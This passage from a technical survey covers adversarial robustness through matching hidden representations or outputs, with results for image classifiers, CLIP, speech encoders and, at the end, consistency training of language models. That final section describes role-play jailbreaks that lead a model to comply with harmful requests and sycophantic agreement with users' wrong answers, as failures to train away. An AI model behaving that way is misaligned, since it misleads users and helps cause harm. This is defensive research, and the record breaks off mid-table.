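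| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 54.74% | 23.60% | 67.51% | 23.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 57.61% | 26.88% | 72.51% | 24.18% |

AR-AT's clean accuracy is 6.6 to 14.9 points higher than TRADES's, but its robust accuracy is lower in three of the four comparisons. Averaging the weights from late in training raised AR-AT's robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 to 54.03% on CIFAR-10 and 27.31% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are higher than TRADES's, but the TRADES networks did not use this averaging. Waseda and colleagues report that AR-AT needs less computation than TRADES, so extra training time does not explain its advantage.

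These comparisons use one setting for each method, but both methods can trade clean accuracy for robustness. At nearly equal robustness on CIFAR-10, AR-AT's advantage in clean accuracy is smaller, at about 2 points. A WRN-34-10 trained with AR-AT and perturbations of up to 9/255 reached 89.83% clean accuracy and 52.60% under AutoAttack. TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, trained with a limit of 5/255, reached 87.76% and 52.63%.

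Most of AR-AT's gain in clean accuracy over TRADES does not require a hidden target. Waseda and colleagues also applied the stop-gradient and separate normalisation to a KL penalty on the outputs, with label losses on both images. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this version reached 85.62% clean accuracy and 48.58% under AutoAttack. It achieved 4.37 points of the 6.57-point gain, with nearly the same robust accuracy. The remaining 2.20 points may come from pairing hidden layers, but AR-AT's predictors could also contribute.

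### Removing the features that attacks exploit

A separate, frozen network can supply the clean representation instead, which also prevents the pairing term from damaging its target. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, use an ordinarily trained network in two ways. One copy stays frozen as the target, and adversarial training fine-tunes the other for 20 epochs. Their method, Adversarial Fine-tuning via Disentanglement (AFD), applies two linear maps to the last hidden representation of each perturbed image:

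u = D_1 h(x') and v = D_2 h(x').

The vector u should hold the features that identify the true class, and v should hold those that the attack has changed. AFD trains D_2 so that the classifier predicts the most probable wrong class from v. It trains the rest of the network with

loss = CE(c(u), y) + γ · d(u, h_0(x)) − β · d(u, v),

where c is the linear classifier, h_0 is the frozen network's last hidden layer and d is cosine distance. The second term pulls u towards the original clean representation, and the third pushes it away from v.

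The separation is incomplete, since a classifier using only v was still correct on 58.17% of clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 65.69% for u. Because D_1 and the linear classifier combine into a single linear layer, the extra maps add nothing to the finished network, so any benefit must come from how they change training.

Zhou and colleagues compared AFD with TRADES, using the same architectures and images.

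| Dataset | Network | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack | AFD: clean | AFD: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.37% | 48.52% | 84.88% | 47.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 85.68% | 49.22% | 88.08% | 51.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.47% | 23.49% | 65.69% | 23.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 57.67% | 25.25% | 68.51% | 27.62% |

The gains in robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 depend on a weak baseline. Waseda and colleagues measured 51.75% for TRADES with this architecture on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for the original 2019 network. AFD's 51.62% is lower than both. Zhou and colleagues reported results from each network's last epoch, which puts methods prone to robust overfitting at a disadvantage.

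AFD's shorter training time is a clearer advantage. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1,510 seconds with AFD, including the initial ordinary training, and 6,360 seconds with TRADES. Zhou and colleagues did not design an attack for AFD, since the finished network has no extra module. AutoAttack tests the whole network, but they did not try an attack that uses hidden features, such as LAFEAT.

### Targets from a diffusion model

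Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, already supply synthetic training images for many of the most robust classifiers. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use their hidden layers. Their loss is

loss = L_AT − λ · cos(q(h(x')), h_diff(x_t)),

where L_AT is the existing adversarial loss (TRADES in the CIFAR experiments), q is a small trainable network, and h_diff is a hidden layer of the frozen diffusion model. The diffusion model receives x_t, a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. Training discards q at the end, so the method does not slow down the finished classifier.

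The table compares the same recipe with and without the alignment term. The architecture and synthetic images are the same within each row. ViT is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Baseline: clean | Baseline: AutoAttack | Aligned: clean | Aligned: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
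| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 93.17% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 68.34% | 35.72% | 69.85% | 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | 68.53% | 36.52% | 69.95% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 74.40% | 54.34% | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 74.67% | 54.88% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

These results are the strongest evidence for a hidden target, because clean and robust accuracy both rise in every row and the baselines are competitive. But other changes can produce similar gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With one million synthetic images, WRN-28-10 reached 64.09% under AutoAttack after 400 epochs with alignment, and 63.96% after 800 epochs without it. With 20 million images, the Improved KL loss, which changes only the output penalty, reached 67.75%, 0.11 points below alignment. Its clean accuracy was 92.16%,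 a full point below alignment's.

Alignment also helped against types of attack the models had not been trained on. On ImageNet, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose by 4.1 points for ConvNeXt-B and 5.1 points for ViT-B/16, both larger gains than under the ℓ∞ attacks used in training.

### Drift relative to class spacing

The amount of drift a representation can tolerate depends on how far apart the classes are. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) define r and R so that representations from different classes are at least 2r apart and those from the same class are at most 2R apart. If r is greater than R, every representation is closer to its own class than to any other, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors.

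By the same inequality, the nearest-neighbour prediction stays correct for any drift below r − R. If 2r is 1.5 and 2R is 1, that limit is 0.25. After a drift of 0.2, for example, a representation is at most 1.2 from examples of its own class and at least 1.3 from all others.

Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA) aims for such spacing at the last hidden layer. It trains the encoder h with

min over h of E [ max over x' in the ball of C(h(x'), y) ],

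where C is a contrastive loss that uses the class labels. The attack looks for an image whose representation moves away from its own class and towards others. Unlike feature pairing, this loss has a direct reason to preserve distances between classes.

Compared with ordinary cross-entropy training, AFA lowered clean accuracy by 1.86% on CIFAR-10 and 8.91% on CIFAR-100. Park and colleagues report higher robust accuracy than earlier adversarial contrastive methods, and state-of-the-art results when they combined AFA with TRADES and diffusion-generated images. Because the drops in clean accuracy are measured against ordinary training, they do not show how AFA compares with output matching. Comparing the two would require training TRADES with and without the AFA loss, on the same images and for the same amount of training.

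### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent perturbation trains a network on direct changes to its hidden representations, as in the multi-step fine-tuning of Kumari and colleagues. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, instead use a single step to make adversarial training cheaper. Their method, SLAT, perturbs the input and selected hidden layers by

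δ_k = η_k · sign(∇_{h_k} L),

where η_k is the step size in layer k. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for all these layers. SLAT then runs the network forward again, adding δ_k at each selected layer.

For small steps, the resulting loss is approximately

L(x) + Σ_k η_k ‖∇_{h_k} L‖_1,

where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values. If a layer's gradient is (3, −1, 0.5) and η is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.45. Training therefore makes the loss less sensitive to hidden changes, but it sets no limit on the distance between h_k(x) and h_k(x').

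On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, SLAT prevented the catastrophic overfitting that ruins ordinary one-step training.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 minutes |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 minutes |

Park and Lee did not include TRADES in this comparison, so the gain is in speed and reliability over other one-step methods. Robustness depended heavily on which layers SLAT perturbed. It normally perturbs the input and the first two groups of layers. When Park and Lee perturbed the input and only the two deeper groups, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. With all four groups, it was 43.58%, and clean accuracy fell to 81.41%. They suggest that early perturbations work better because the part of the network after an early layer includes all the later layers.

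Encoder language models show the opposite pattern. These models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, turn a text into a representation that a classifier can read. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, found that the last layer was the best place to perturb them. Their method, SMAAT, uses the loss

min over g of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of CE(g(h_l(x) + δ), y) ],

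where h_l is the frozen encoder up to the chosen layer and g is the part that training updates.

SMAAT chooses which layer to perturb by intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a layer's representations. When this number is small relative to the layer's size, a perturbation is more likely to leave the region that real inputs occupy. Altinisik and colleagues hypothesise that training on points outside this region improves robustness and that training on points inside it improves clean accuracy. Relative to layer size, intrinsic dimension fell with depth in BERT and RoBERTa but rose in the image models and text-generating models they tested. For the models where it rose, SMAAT would be the same as ordinary adversarial training at the first layer.

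AutoAttack searches over continuous changes, so it does not apply directly to words. Altinisik and colleagues instead used three attacks that replace words with similar ones, and the table gives average accuracy under these attacks. FreeLB++, an existing method, perturbs the model's first layer.

| BERT task | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNEWS) | Ordinary | 94.5% | 34.2% |
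| News topics (AGNEWS) | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 47.1% |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | SMAAT | 94.6% | 73.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Ordinary | 92.2% | 8.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 32.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | SMAAT | 92.2% | 67.4% |
| Business reviews (YELP) | Ordinary | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| Business reviews (YELP) | FreeLB++ | 95.6% | 10.6% |
| Business reviews (YELP) | SMAAT | 97.0% | 75.9% |

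When Altinisik and colleagues moved the perturbation to progressively later layers of BERT on YELP, robustness increased and clean accuracy hardly changed. Their method, SMAAT, used 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training.

The large gains need confirmation with attacks designed specifically against SMAAT. Word-substitution attacks search for replacements that change the classifier's scores, so training that flattens those scores could make the search fail even when adversarial texts still exist. The study also doesn't compare SMAAT with TRADES.

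### Gradient-feature alignment

DeepDefense, which Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, introduced, aims to limit how much perturbations grow from layer to layer. It does this by aligning each hidden representation with the gradient of the loss at that layer:

loss = L_task + Σ_l β_l [1 − cos(∇_{h_l} L_task, h_l)].

If the gradient at a layer is parallel to the representation, a small change perpendicular to it leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Lin and colleagues argue that perpendicular changes are the main danger, because parallel ones mostly rescale features already present.

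An ℓ∞ attacker can choose a change that is not perpendicular to the input. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), parallel to it. The perpendicular change (0.04, −0.03) has no first-order effect, but (0.01, 0.01) raises the loss by 0.007. If the gradient were (0.4, −0.3), perpendicular to the input, the change (0.01, −0.01) would raise the loss by the same amount. The worst first-order increase is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The alignment term does not limit that norm or how much each layer stretches a perturbation.

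The experimental results are unreliable. Lin and colleagues reported that an undefended small convolutional network kept 86.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The same network kept only 0.12% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, so the first figure cannot be correct.

Other results suggest gradient masking. DeepDefense had 74.57% accuracy under PGD, 57.82% under APGD and 19.35% under targeted APGD. A PGD-trained network had 28.04% under targeted APGD, so the most effective attack reversed the ranking of the two defences. Lin and colleagues attacked only images that every network classified correctly, so these figures can't be compared with ordinary robust accuracy. They mention a slight loss of clean accuracy and don't compare DeepDefense with TRADES.

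### Does lower drift explain the gains?

Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed representations at the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. LBGAT, an existing method, trains a network to match its logits on a perturbed image to a separate network's logits on the clean image.

| Training | Cosine similarity | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feature pairing | 0.9985 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
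| TRADES | 0.9693 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.9423 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| MART | 0.9390 | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 85.00% | 48.85% |

The methods rank differently by robust accuracy than by similarity. Simple feature pairing has by far the least drift but ranks fifth under AutoAttack, and LBGAT ranks second despite having the most drift. AR-AT has almost the same similarity as standard adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is 6.6 points higher. TRADES has less drift than standard adversarial training at this layer, which the earlier comparisons between whole networks could not measure directly.

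A pairing loss can make paired representations more similar by making the representations of all images similar. In a two-dimensional plot, simple feature pairing separated the classes less clearly than AR-AT did. AR-AT's loss also limits drift only loosely, because it compares the predictor's output with a clean representation from the auxiliary normalisation layers, and the finished network uses neither the predictor nor those layers.

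Measurements on Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned networks are also mixed. The largest difference in any one feature between clean and perturbed images was 0.212 for AFD, 0.236 for plain adversarial fine-tuning and 0.453 for ARREST, which pulls features towards those of a frozen ordinary network. AFD, with the smallest difference, had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. But ARREST had nearly twice the difference of plain fine-tuning and slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 46.23% compared with 45.48%. The differences have no common scale, so they show only that a smaller raw difference does not guarantee higher robustness.

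SMAAT separates drift from robustness more clearly because it freezes the encoder. A given change to the text moves the perturbed layer's representation exactly as far as it did before training, so any increase in robustness must come from the classifier that takes this representation as input.

The effect of diffusion alignment depends on the content of the target. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same architecture trained to classify noisy images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 64.09% to 62.62%. The baseline without alignment reached 63.35%, so pulling perturbed representations towards a fixed clean target was not enough to improve robustness.

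They attribute this to the more varied features that diffusion models supply. They counted how many principal components (the directions in which clean representations vary most) a classifier needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Alignment raised this number from 14 to 42 without synthetic images and from 11 to 15 with them.

They also passed only the largest components of perturbed representations to the classifier. As they added components, robust accuracy rose, peaked at between 9 and 23 components depending on the training method, and then fell. This suggests that much of the harmful drift lies in directions where clean images vary little, which a measure of total drift can easily miss. The filter is not a defence in itself, because an attacker could adapt to it.

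## When later tasks read the hidden layers

Developers often train one large encoder, freeze its weights and reuse it for many tasks. The encoder turns an image, recording or text into a vector called an embedding, and each task adds its own reader. A new reader may respond to drift that did not affect the encoder's original output, as the second reader did in the two-coordinate example. Whether stabilising the final output is enough therefore depends on which layers the later readers use.

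### FARE and the final embedding

FARE fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that a perturbed image keeps the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, train it with

loss = max over x' in the ball of ‖φ(x') − φ_0(x)‖²,

where φ is the encoder in training and φ_0 is a frozen copy of the original. The loss needs neither labels nor CLIP's text encoder.

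The clean image lies in its own ball, so a small loss also keeps φ(x) close to φ_0(x). Systems built on CLIP can therefore switch to the new encoder without retraining. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the encoder with cross-entropy on the class names of ImageNet, which can distort the embeddings of other categories. Its loss also depends only on cosine similarity, so it does not constrain the length of the embedding, which some later systems use.

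A stable final embedding limits how much the output can change in any system that reads only that embedding. If the system has Lipschitz constant K, its output changes by at most K times the distance between φ(x') and φ_0(x). Drift in earlier layers doesn't weaken this bound, because it can affect the system only through φ(x'). Schlarmann and colleagues prove a version of this bound for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Each similarity changes by at most 2/‖φ_0(x)‖ times the distance between the two image embeddings. If the original embedding has length 10 and the distance is 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1, so CLIP still picks the same class if it led by more than 0.2. Schlarmann and colleagues state the result for clean images, but the proof works for any two embeddings.

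Fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table compares encoders trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and its zero-shot figures are averages over 13 datasets. LLaVA is a language model that answers questions about images using a frozen CLIP encoder. Its score is an average over two captioning and two question-answering datasets.

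| Encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 54.2% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 61.1% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mainly on clean images. FARE also stopped attacks that try to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence. These attacks succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE.

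### Readers of other tokens

CLIP's image encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image, plus a class token that summarises the whole image. FARE's loss covers only the final class token, but LLaVA uses tokens from the second-last layer, so LLaVA's robustness does not follow from the bound.

In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues included all the tokens in the loss, but this used more memory and computation without improving the results. One possible reason is that the final class token depends on all the tokens in the previous layer, so stabilising the class token also limits some of their drift.

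That indirect protection is incomplete. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked only the image encoder and measured the quality of LLaVA's captions. With the original CLIP and a limit of 2/255, attacking the class token lowered the caption score from 115.5 to 43.6, while attacking the patch tokens lowered it to 10.8. At 8/255, a patch-token attack lowered the score from 115.5 to 3.7 with the original CLIP and from 102.4 to 48.6 with a FARE encoder. FARE therefore protects the patch tokens to some extent, but the 48.6 probably overstates its robustness, because Schlarmann and colleagues lowered the score to 40.9 at only 4/255 by attacking the whole of LLaVA.

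Stabilising an embedding can also fail to protect a classifier that uses it. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested DINO, an image encoder trained without labels, in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. They fine-tuned it with DeACL, which uses cosine similarity to keep the embeddings of clean images close to those from the original encoder, and the embeddings of perturbed images close to those of the clean images. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 91% on clean images and 73% under an attack that moved the embedding as far as possible, but only 2% under an attack on the classifier's loss.

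The two attacks had the same limit, 8/255, but maximised different quantities. The remaining drift was evidently large enough to cause errors when an attacker chose its direction. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that the method failed because they had fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet and tested it on other data. On STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, accuracy under the classifier attack was 23%. The cosine loss may also have contributed, since it ignores changes in vector length.

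### Mixtures of layers

Speech systems often use many of the encoder's layers, learning a weighted average of them along with a small classifier for each task. The weights differ between tasks because the layers hold different information. *VARAN* (2025) summarises evidence that, in the speech encoder WavLM, the early and middle layers get more weight in tasks that identify speakers, while information about sounds and words is concentrated in higher layers.

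Mousavi and colleagues studied how to make such an encoder robust before anyone knows which layers a task will use. Let q_l(x) be the representation at layer l, averaged over time, centred and scaled. The task's classifier reads

z(x) = Σ_l α_l q_l(x), with α_l ≥ 0 and Σ_l α_l = 1,

and gives class k the score w_k·z + b_k. The movement r = z(x') − z(x) is the drift of this mixed representation.

Whether the movement can change the prediction depends on the margin. For the true class y and another class j, the signed distance from z to the boundary between them is

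m_j(z) = [(w_y − w_j)·z + b_y − b_j] / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

The margin m(x) is the smallest of these distances over all j. A movement r changes m_j by the inner product of r with a vector of length 1, and therefore by at most ‖r‖. If

‖r‖ < m(x),

every m_j stays positive and the prediction stays correct. For example, suppose the true class leads its only competitor by 2 points and ‖w_y − w_j‖ is 5. The margin is 0.4, so a movement of 0.3 cannot change the prediction. A movement of 0.5 can, but only if enough of it points towards the boundary. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) had already proved that the robustness of a representation limits how much a linear predictor that reads it can be harmed.

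The weights α_l are unknown when the encoder is trained, but the triangle inequality gives a bound that holds for all of them:

‖r‖ ≤ Σ_l α_l ‖q_l(x') − q_l(x)‖ ≤ max over l of ‖q_l(x') − q_l(x)‖.

The weighted average of the layers' drifts cannot exceed the largest drift, so limiting the largest drift limits how far any mixture of the layers can move. Limiting only the last layer's drift guarantees a limit only for a task that puts all its weight on that layer. Suppose the last layer drifts by 0.1 and an earlier one by 2. The input to a task that reads only the last layer moves by 0.1, but the input to a task that weights the two equally can move by up to 1.05. If both layers drifted by 0.4, no mixture of them could move by more than 0.4.

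### Training on the worst layer

Mousavi and colleagues measure each layer's squared drift d_l over short time frames, on the fixed scale described earlier. Averaging a recording's frames cannot increase this value, so √d_l limits the drift that a later classifier sees. The training loss combines the layers with a smooth maximum:

S(d) = (1/β) log[(1/L) Σ_l exp(β d_l)],

where L is the number of layers. S(d) is never larger than the worst layer's value and never more than log(L)/β below it. When β is close to 0, it approaches the ordinary average.

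With 24 layers and the β of 30 used in the experiments, the gap is at most 0.106. If one layer has a squared drift of 1 and the other 23 have 0.2, the average is 0.23 but S(d) is 0.89, and nearly all of the gradient goes to the worst layer. If the worst layer's squared drift is 0.25 instead, its share of the gradient falls to 16%. Training therefore acts mostly on the least stable layer at first, then more evenly across layers as their drifts become similar.

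The full loss is

loss = max over x' of S(d) + λP(x),

where P(x), the preservation term, is the average squared distance, over all layers, between the new and original encoders' representations of the clean recording. FARE's single term both limits drift and preserves clean embeddings, but only at the final output.

The bound explains the choice of loss but is too loose to certify individual predictions. If every layer had a squared drift of 0.01, no mixture could move by more than 0.1, but the limit calculated from S(d) would be √(0.01 + 0.106), or 0.34.

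### The speech experiments

Mousavi and colleagues tested three speech encoders, Wav2Vec2 Large, HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, on four tasks: spotting keywords, recognising a speaker's intent, identifying the speaker and recognising emotion. They fine-tuned each encoder on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, froze it, and then trained the layer weights and a linear classifier on clean recordings. Perturbations were at least 30 dB quieter than the recording, so their Euclidean length was at most 3.2% of the recording's.

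The evaluation used four gradient-based attacks with 50 steps and two restarts. One maximised the cross-entropy, a second reduced the margin, a third moved the mixed representation as far as possible, and the fourth shaped the noise to be harder to hear. A prediction counted as robust only if it stayed correct under all four.

To test whether the last layer was enough, Mousavi and colleagues kept the preservation term but replaced S(d) with the last layer's drift. They also trained a FARE-style version. The table gives robust accuracy on Wav2Vec2.

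| Training | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| FARE-style | 39.7% | 36.8% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Last layer only | 38.2% | 36.1% | 15.6% | 9.8% |
| All layers | 62.2% | 61.0% | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| All layers, then larger margins | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |
| Full adversarial training for each task | 82.9% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 38.7% |

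All-layer training was more robust than last-layer training on every task, by 16.7 to 24.9 points. The other encoders showed the same pattern. For HuBERT, last-layer training added an average of 25.6 points over the original encoder, while all-layer training added 46.6. For WavLM, the average gains were 26.1 and 48.8 points.

Further tests on Wav2Vec2 separated the effects of the loss's parts. The table shows average changes from the original encoder, before any margin training.

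| Training | Movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | −37.5% | −3.0 points | +22.6 points |
| Average of all layers | −72.9% | −2.2 points | +39.3 points |
| Smooth maximum, no preservation term | −93.2% | −20.8 points | +13.5 points |
| Smooth maximum with preservation term | −81.8% | −2.1 points | +43.8 points |

Most of the advantage over last-layer training came from including the other layers. Averaging them added 16.7 points, and emphasising the worst layer added another 4.5. On the intent task, last-layer training produced the lowest drift at the last layer but the highest at most earlier ones, which is the weakness the bound predicts. However, the comparison changes both the penalty and the training attack, because the attack maximises whichever drift the loss measures.

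Removing the preservation term reduced movement the most but gave the smallest gain in robust accuracy. Without the term, training can reduce movement by making the representations of different recordings more alike, which also reduces the margins between classes. The 20.8-point drop on clean recordings probably occurred because the encoder had lost information that the tasks needed. Shrinking every representation equally would not by itself explain the drop, since Mousavi and colleagues trained the classifier afterwards and it could have adjusted to the new scale.

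The attack results also show that accuracy depends on the direction in which the representation moves. For the fully trained Wav2Vec2 system, intent accuracy was 84.6% under the attack that maximised movement and 68.3% under the attack that reduced the margin. The mismatch between drift and harm that Kovalev and Manocha found with everyday noise also persisted in the mixed representation. On intent recognition with white noise at 20 dB, noise in pauses caused 2.4 times as much drift as noise during speech before the layers were mixed, and still caused 1.7 times as much afterwards.

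### Margins, cost and limits

Increasing the classifier's margin can still improve robustness after a task's layer weights have been learned. Mousavi and colleagues froze the encoder and the layer weights, then trained the classifier to increase a smooth version of the margin m(x) on clean recordings. Dividing by ‖w_y − w_j‖ prevents the classifier from increasing the margin just by enlarging its own weights. Across all encoders and tasks, this training raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

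Full adversarial training, which updates the encoder separately for each task, remained more robust than the two-stage method. On Wav2Vec2 it averaged 63.0%, compared with 50.4% for the two-stage method. It took 10.7 GPU-hours per task. The two-stage method took 18.9 GPU-hours once for the encoder, plus 0.37 for each task, so it needs less total compute from the second task onwards.

The evidence comes from a single preprint. Its repeated runs used one fine-tuned checkpoint of each encoder and varied only the task training, so they do not show how much the results depend on the encoder's own training run. Robust accuracy on Wav2Vec2 stopped falling with more attack steps or restarts, but all four attacks used gradients and could have missed gradient masking. The losses match hidden vectors, whereas TRADES matches class probabilities, so the experiments do not show how well the hidden layers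 of a TRADES classifier would serve new tasks.

### Related tests with images and text

A comparison of layers on images showed a much smaller effect. *TAME* (2026) adapts CLIP at test time by tuning its prompts, partly with a loss that aligns adversarial features with clean ones. Robust accuracy was 59.29% when the loss covered layers 10 to 12 and 61.09% when it covered all layers. Covering early-to-middle layers worked best. In speech, the difference came from later tasks that read the hidden layers. Zero-shot classification reads only the final embedding, so this test includes no such tasks.

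Other work improves the final embedding instead. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a FARE-like term and add one that pulls a perturbed image's embedding towards the image's own caption and away from another image's. They report better robustness than FARE on classification, captioning and question answering.

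*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder. The training attack tries up to 50 positions in a sentence, picks the most harmful one, and then tries up to 50 replacement characters there. Accuracy at classifying news by topic under one-character attacks rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on a single random edit gave about half that gain, whereas random noise had given image classifiers almost no protection. The new encoder also improved the images that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated from altered prompts, without retraining of the rest of the model.

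*SegDINO* (2025), which divides images into labelled regions, is a closer visual counterpart to the speech systems. Its decoder reads several layers of a frozen DINOv3 encoder, so stabilising only the final layer would not limit drift in the other layers it reads.

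## Output and activation matching in language models

Language models can also change their answers when someone adds text that should make no difference. If a user mentions a wrong opinion, the model may agree instead of correcting it, which researchers call sycophancy. In one kind of jailbreak, a user places a harmful request inside a role-play story, and the model may comply although it would refuse the plain request. Consistency training applies output matching to such failures by training the model to respond to the altered prompt as it would to the clean one.

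### From pixel changes to added text

The perturbed input x' is now a wrapped prompt, which is the clean prompt x with some added text, called a wrapper. No norm limits the change, so a wrapper can be a few words or several pages long. Whether the right answer should stay the same depends on what the wrapper means. Adding "I think the answer is B" shouldn't affect the answer to an arithmetic question, but adding "reply in French" should. Developers therefore have to choose wrappers that the model ought to ignore.

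Training usually uses a fixed set of wrappers, with no inner maximisation to search for the most harmful one. These wrappers are more informative than the random noise that failed to protect image classifiers, because people chose them to represent known failures. But a model that withstands them may still fail when an attacker searches for new ones.

The output also differs because a language model predicts one token at a time. The probability of a response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. There are too many possible responses to compare two output distributions in full, so training uses sampled responses.

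### Matching responses

Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The original model, with weights θ_0, first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes that answer more probable on the wrapped prompt:

loss_BCT = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x', y_1, …, y_(t−1)), with y sampled from p_θ0(· | x).

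Averaged over many sampled responses, this loss is the cross-entropy between the original model's output distribution on x and the trained model's output distribution on x'. For example, suppose two possible answers have probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on the clean prompt and (0.4, 0.6) on the wrapped one. The loss is 0.916 nats when the sampled target is the first answer and 0.511 when it is the second. The average, weighted by the clean probabilities, is the cross-entropy, 0.876. As in the original TRADES loss, the cross-entropy exceeds the KL divergence by the entropy of the clean output. That entropy is constant here because the original model is frozen.

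BCT is therefore output matching with a frozen clean target. Its frozen targets already differ between prompts, so BCT doesn't need the label loss that stops a TRADES network from giving every input the same output. BCT also trains the model to reproduce the whole response, including its wording and any written reasoning.

### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that matches hidden representations, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT acts on the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer of a transformer adds its result. Its loss is

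loss_ACT = average over l and t of ‖h_θ,l,t(x') − sg(h_θ0,l,t(x))‖²,

where h_θ,l,t is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and sg is the stop-gradient operation. The target again comes from the original model.

The two prompts differ in length, so ACT compares activations only over the longest run of tokens that the prompts share at the end. This shared ending includes the whole question if the user's opinion comes before it, but may contain only the tokens that close the user's message if the opinion comes after. In early experiments, matching activations at all token positions led to divergent behaviour.

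ACT leaves the representations of the added text unconstrained. When the model writes its response, it can still attend directly to that text, so even an ACT loss of zero would not guarantee the same response.

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether substituting clean activations would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on wrapped prompts and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time without substitution, 65% with substitution at one intermediate layer, and 86% with substitution at all layers. The remaining 14% could be factual errors, or cases in which the model attended to the user's suggestion while writing its response, after substitution had stopped.

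Matching many layers therefore removed more of the suggestion's influence than matching one. But substitution supplies the clean activations exactly, whereas training has to reproduce them by changing the weights. After ACT, the same model avoided the suggestion 64.0% of the time, an improvement about two fifths as large as the one from substitution at all layers. When Irpan and colleagues updated only the second half of the layers, the model avoided the suggestion 60.0% of the time.

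### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

For the sycophancy tests, Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's suggestion on MMLU, followed by its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
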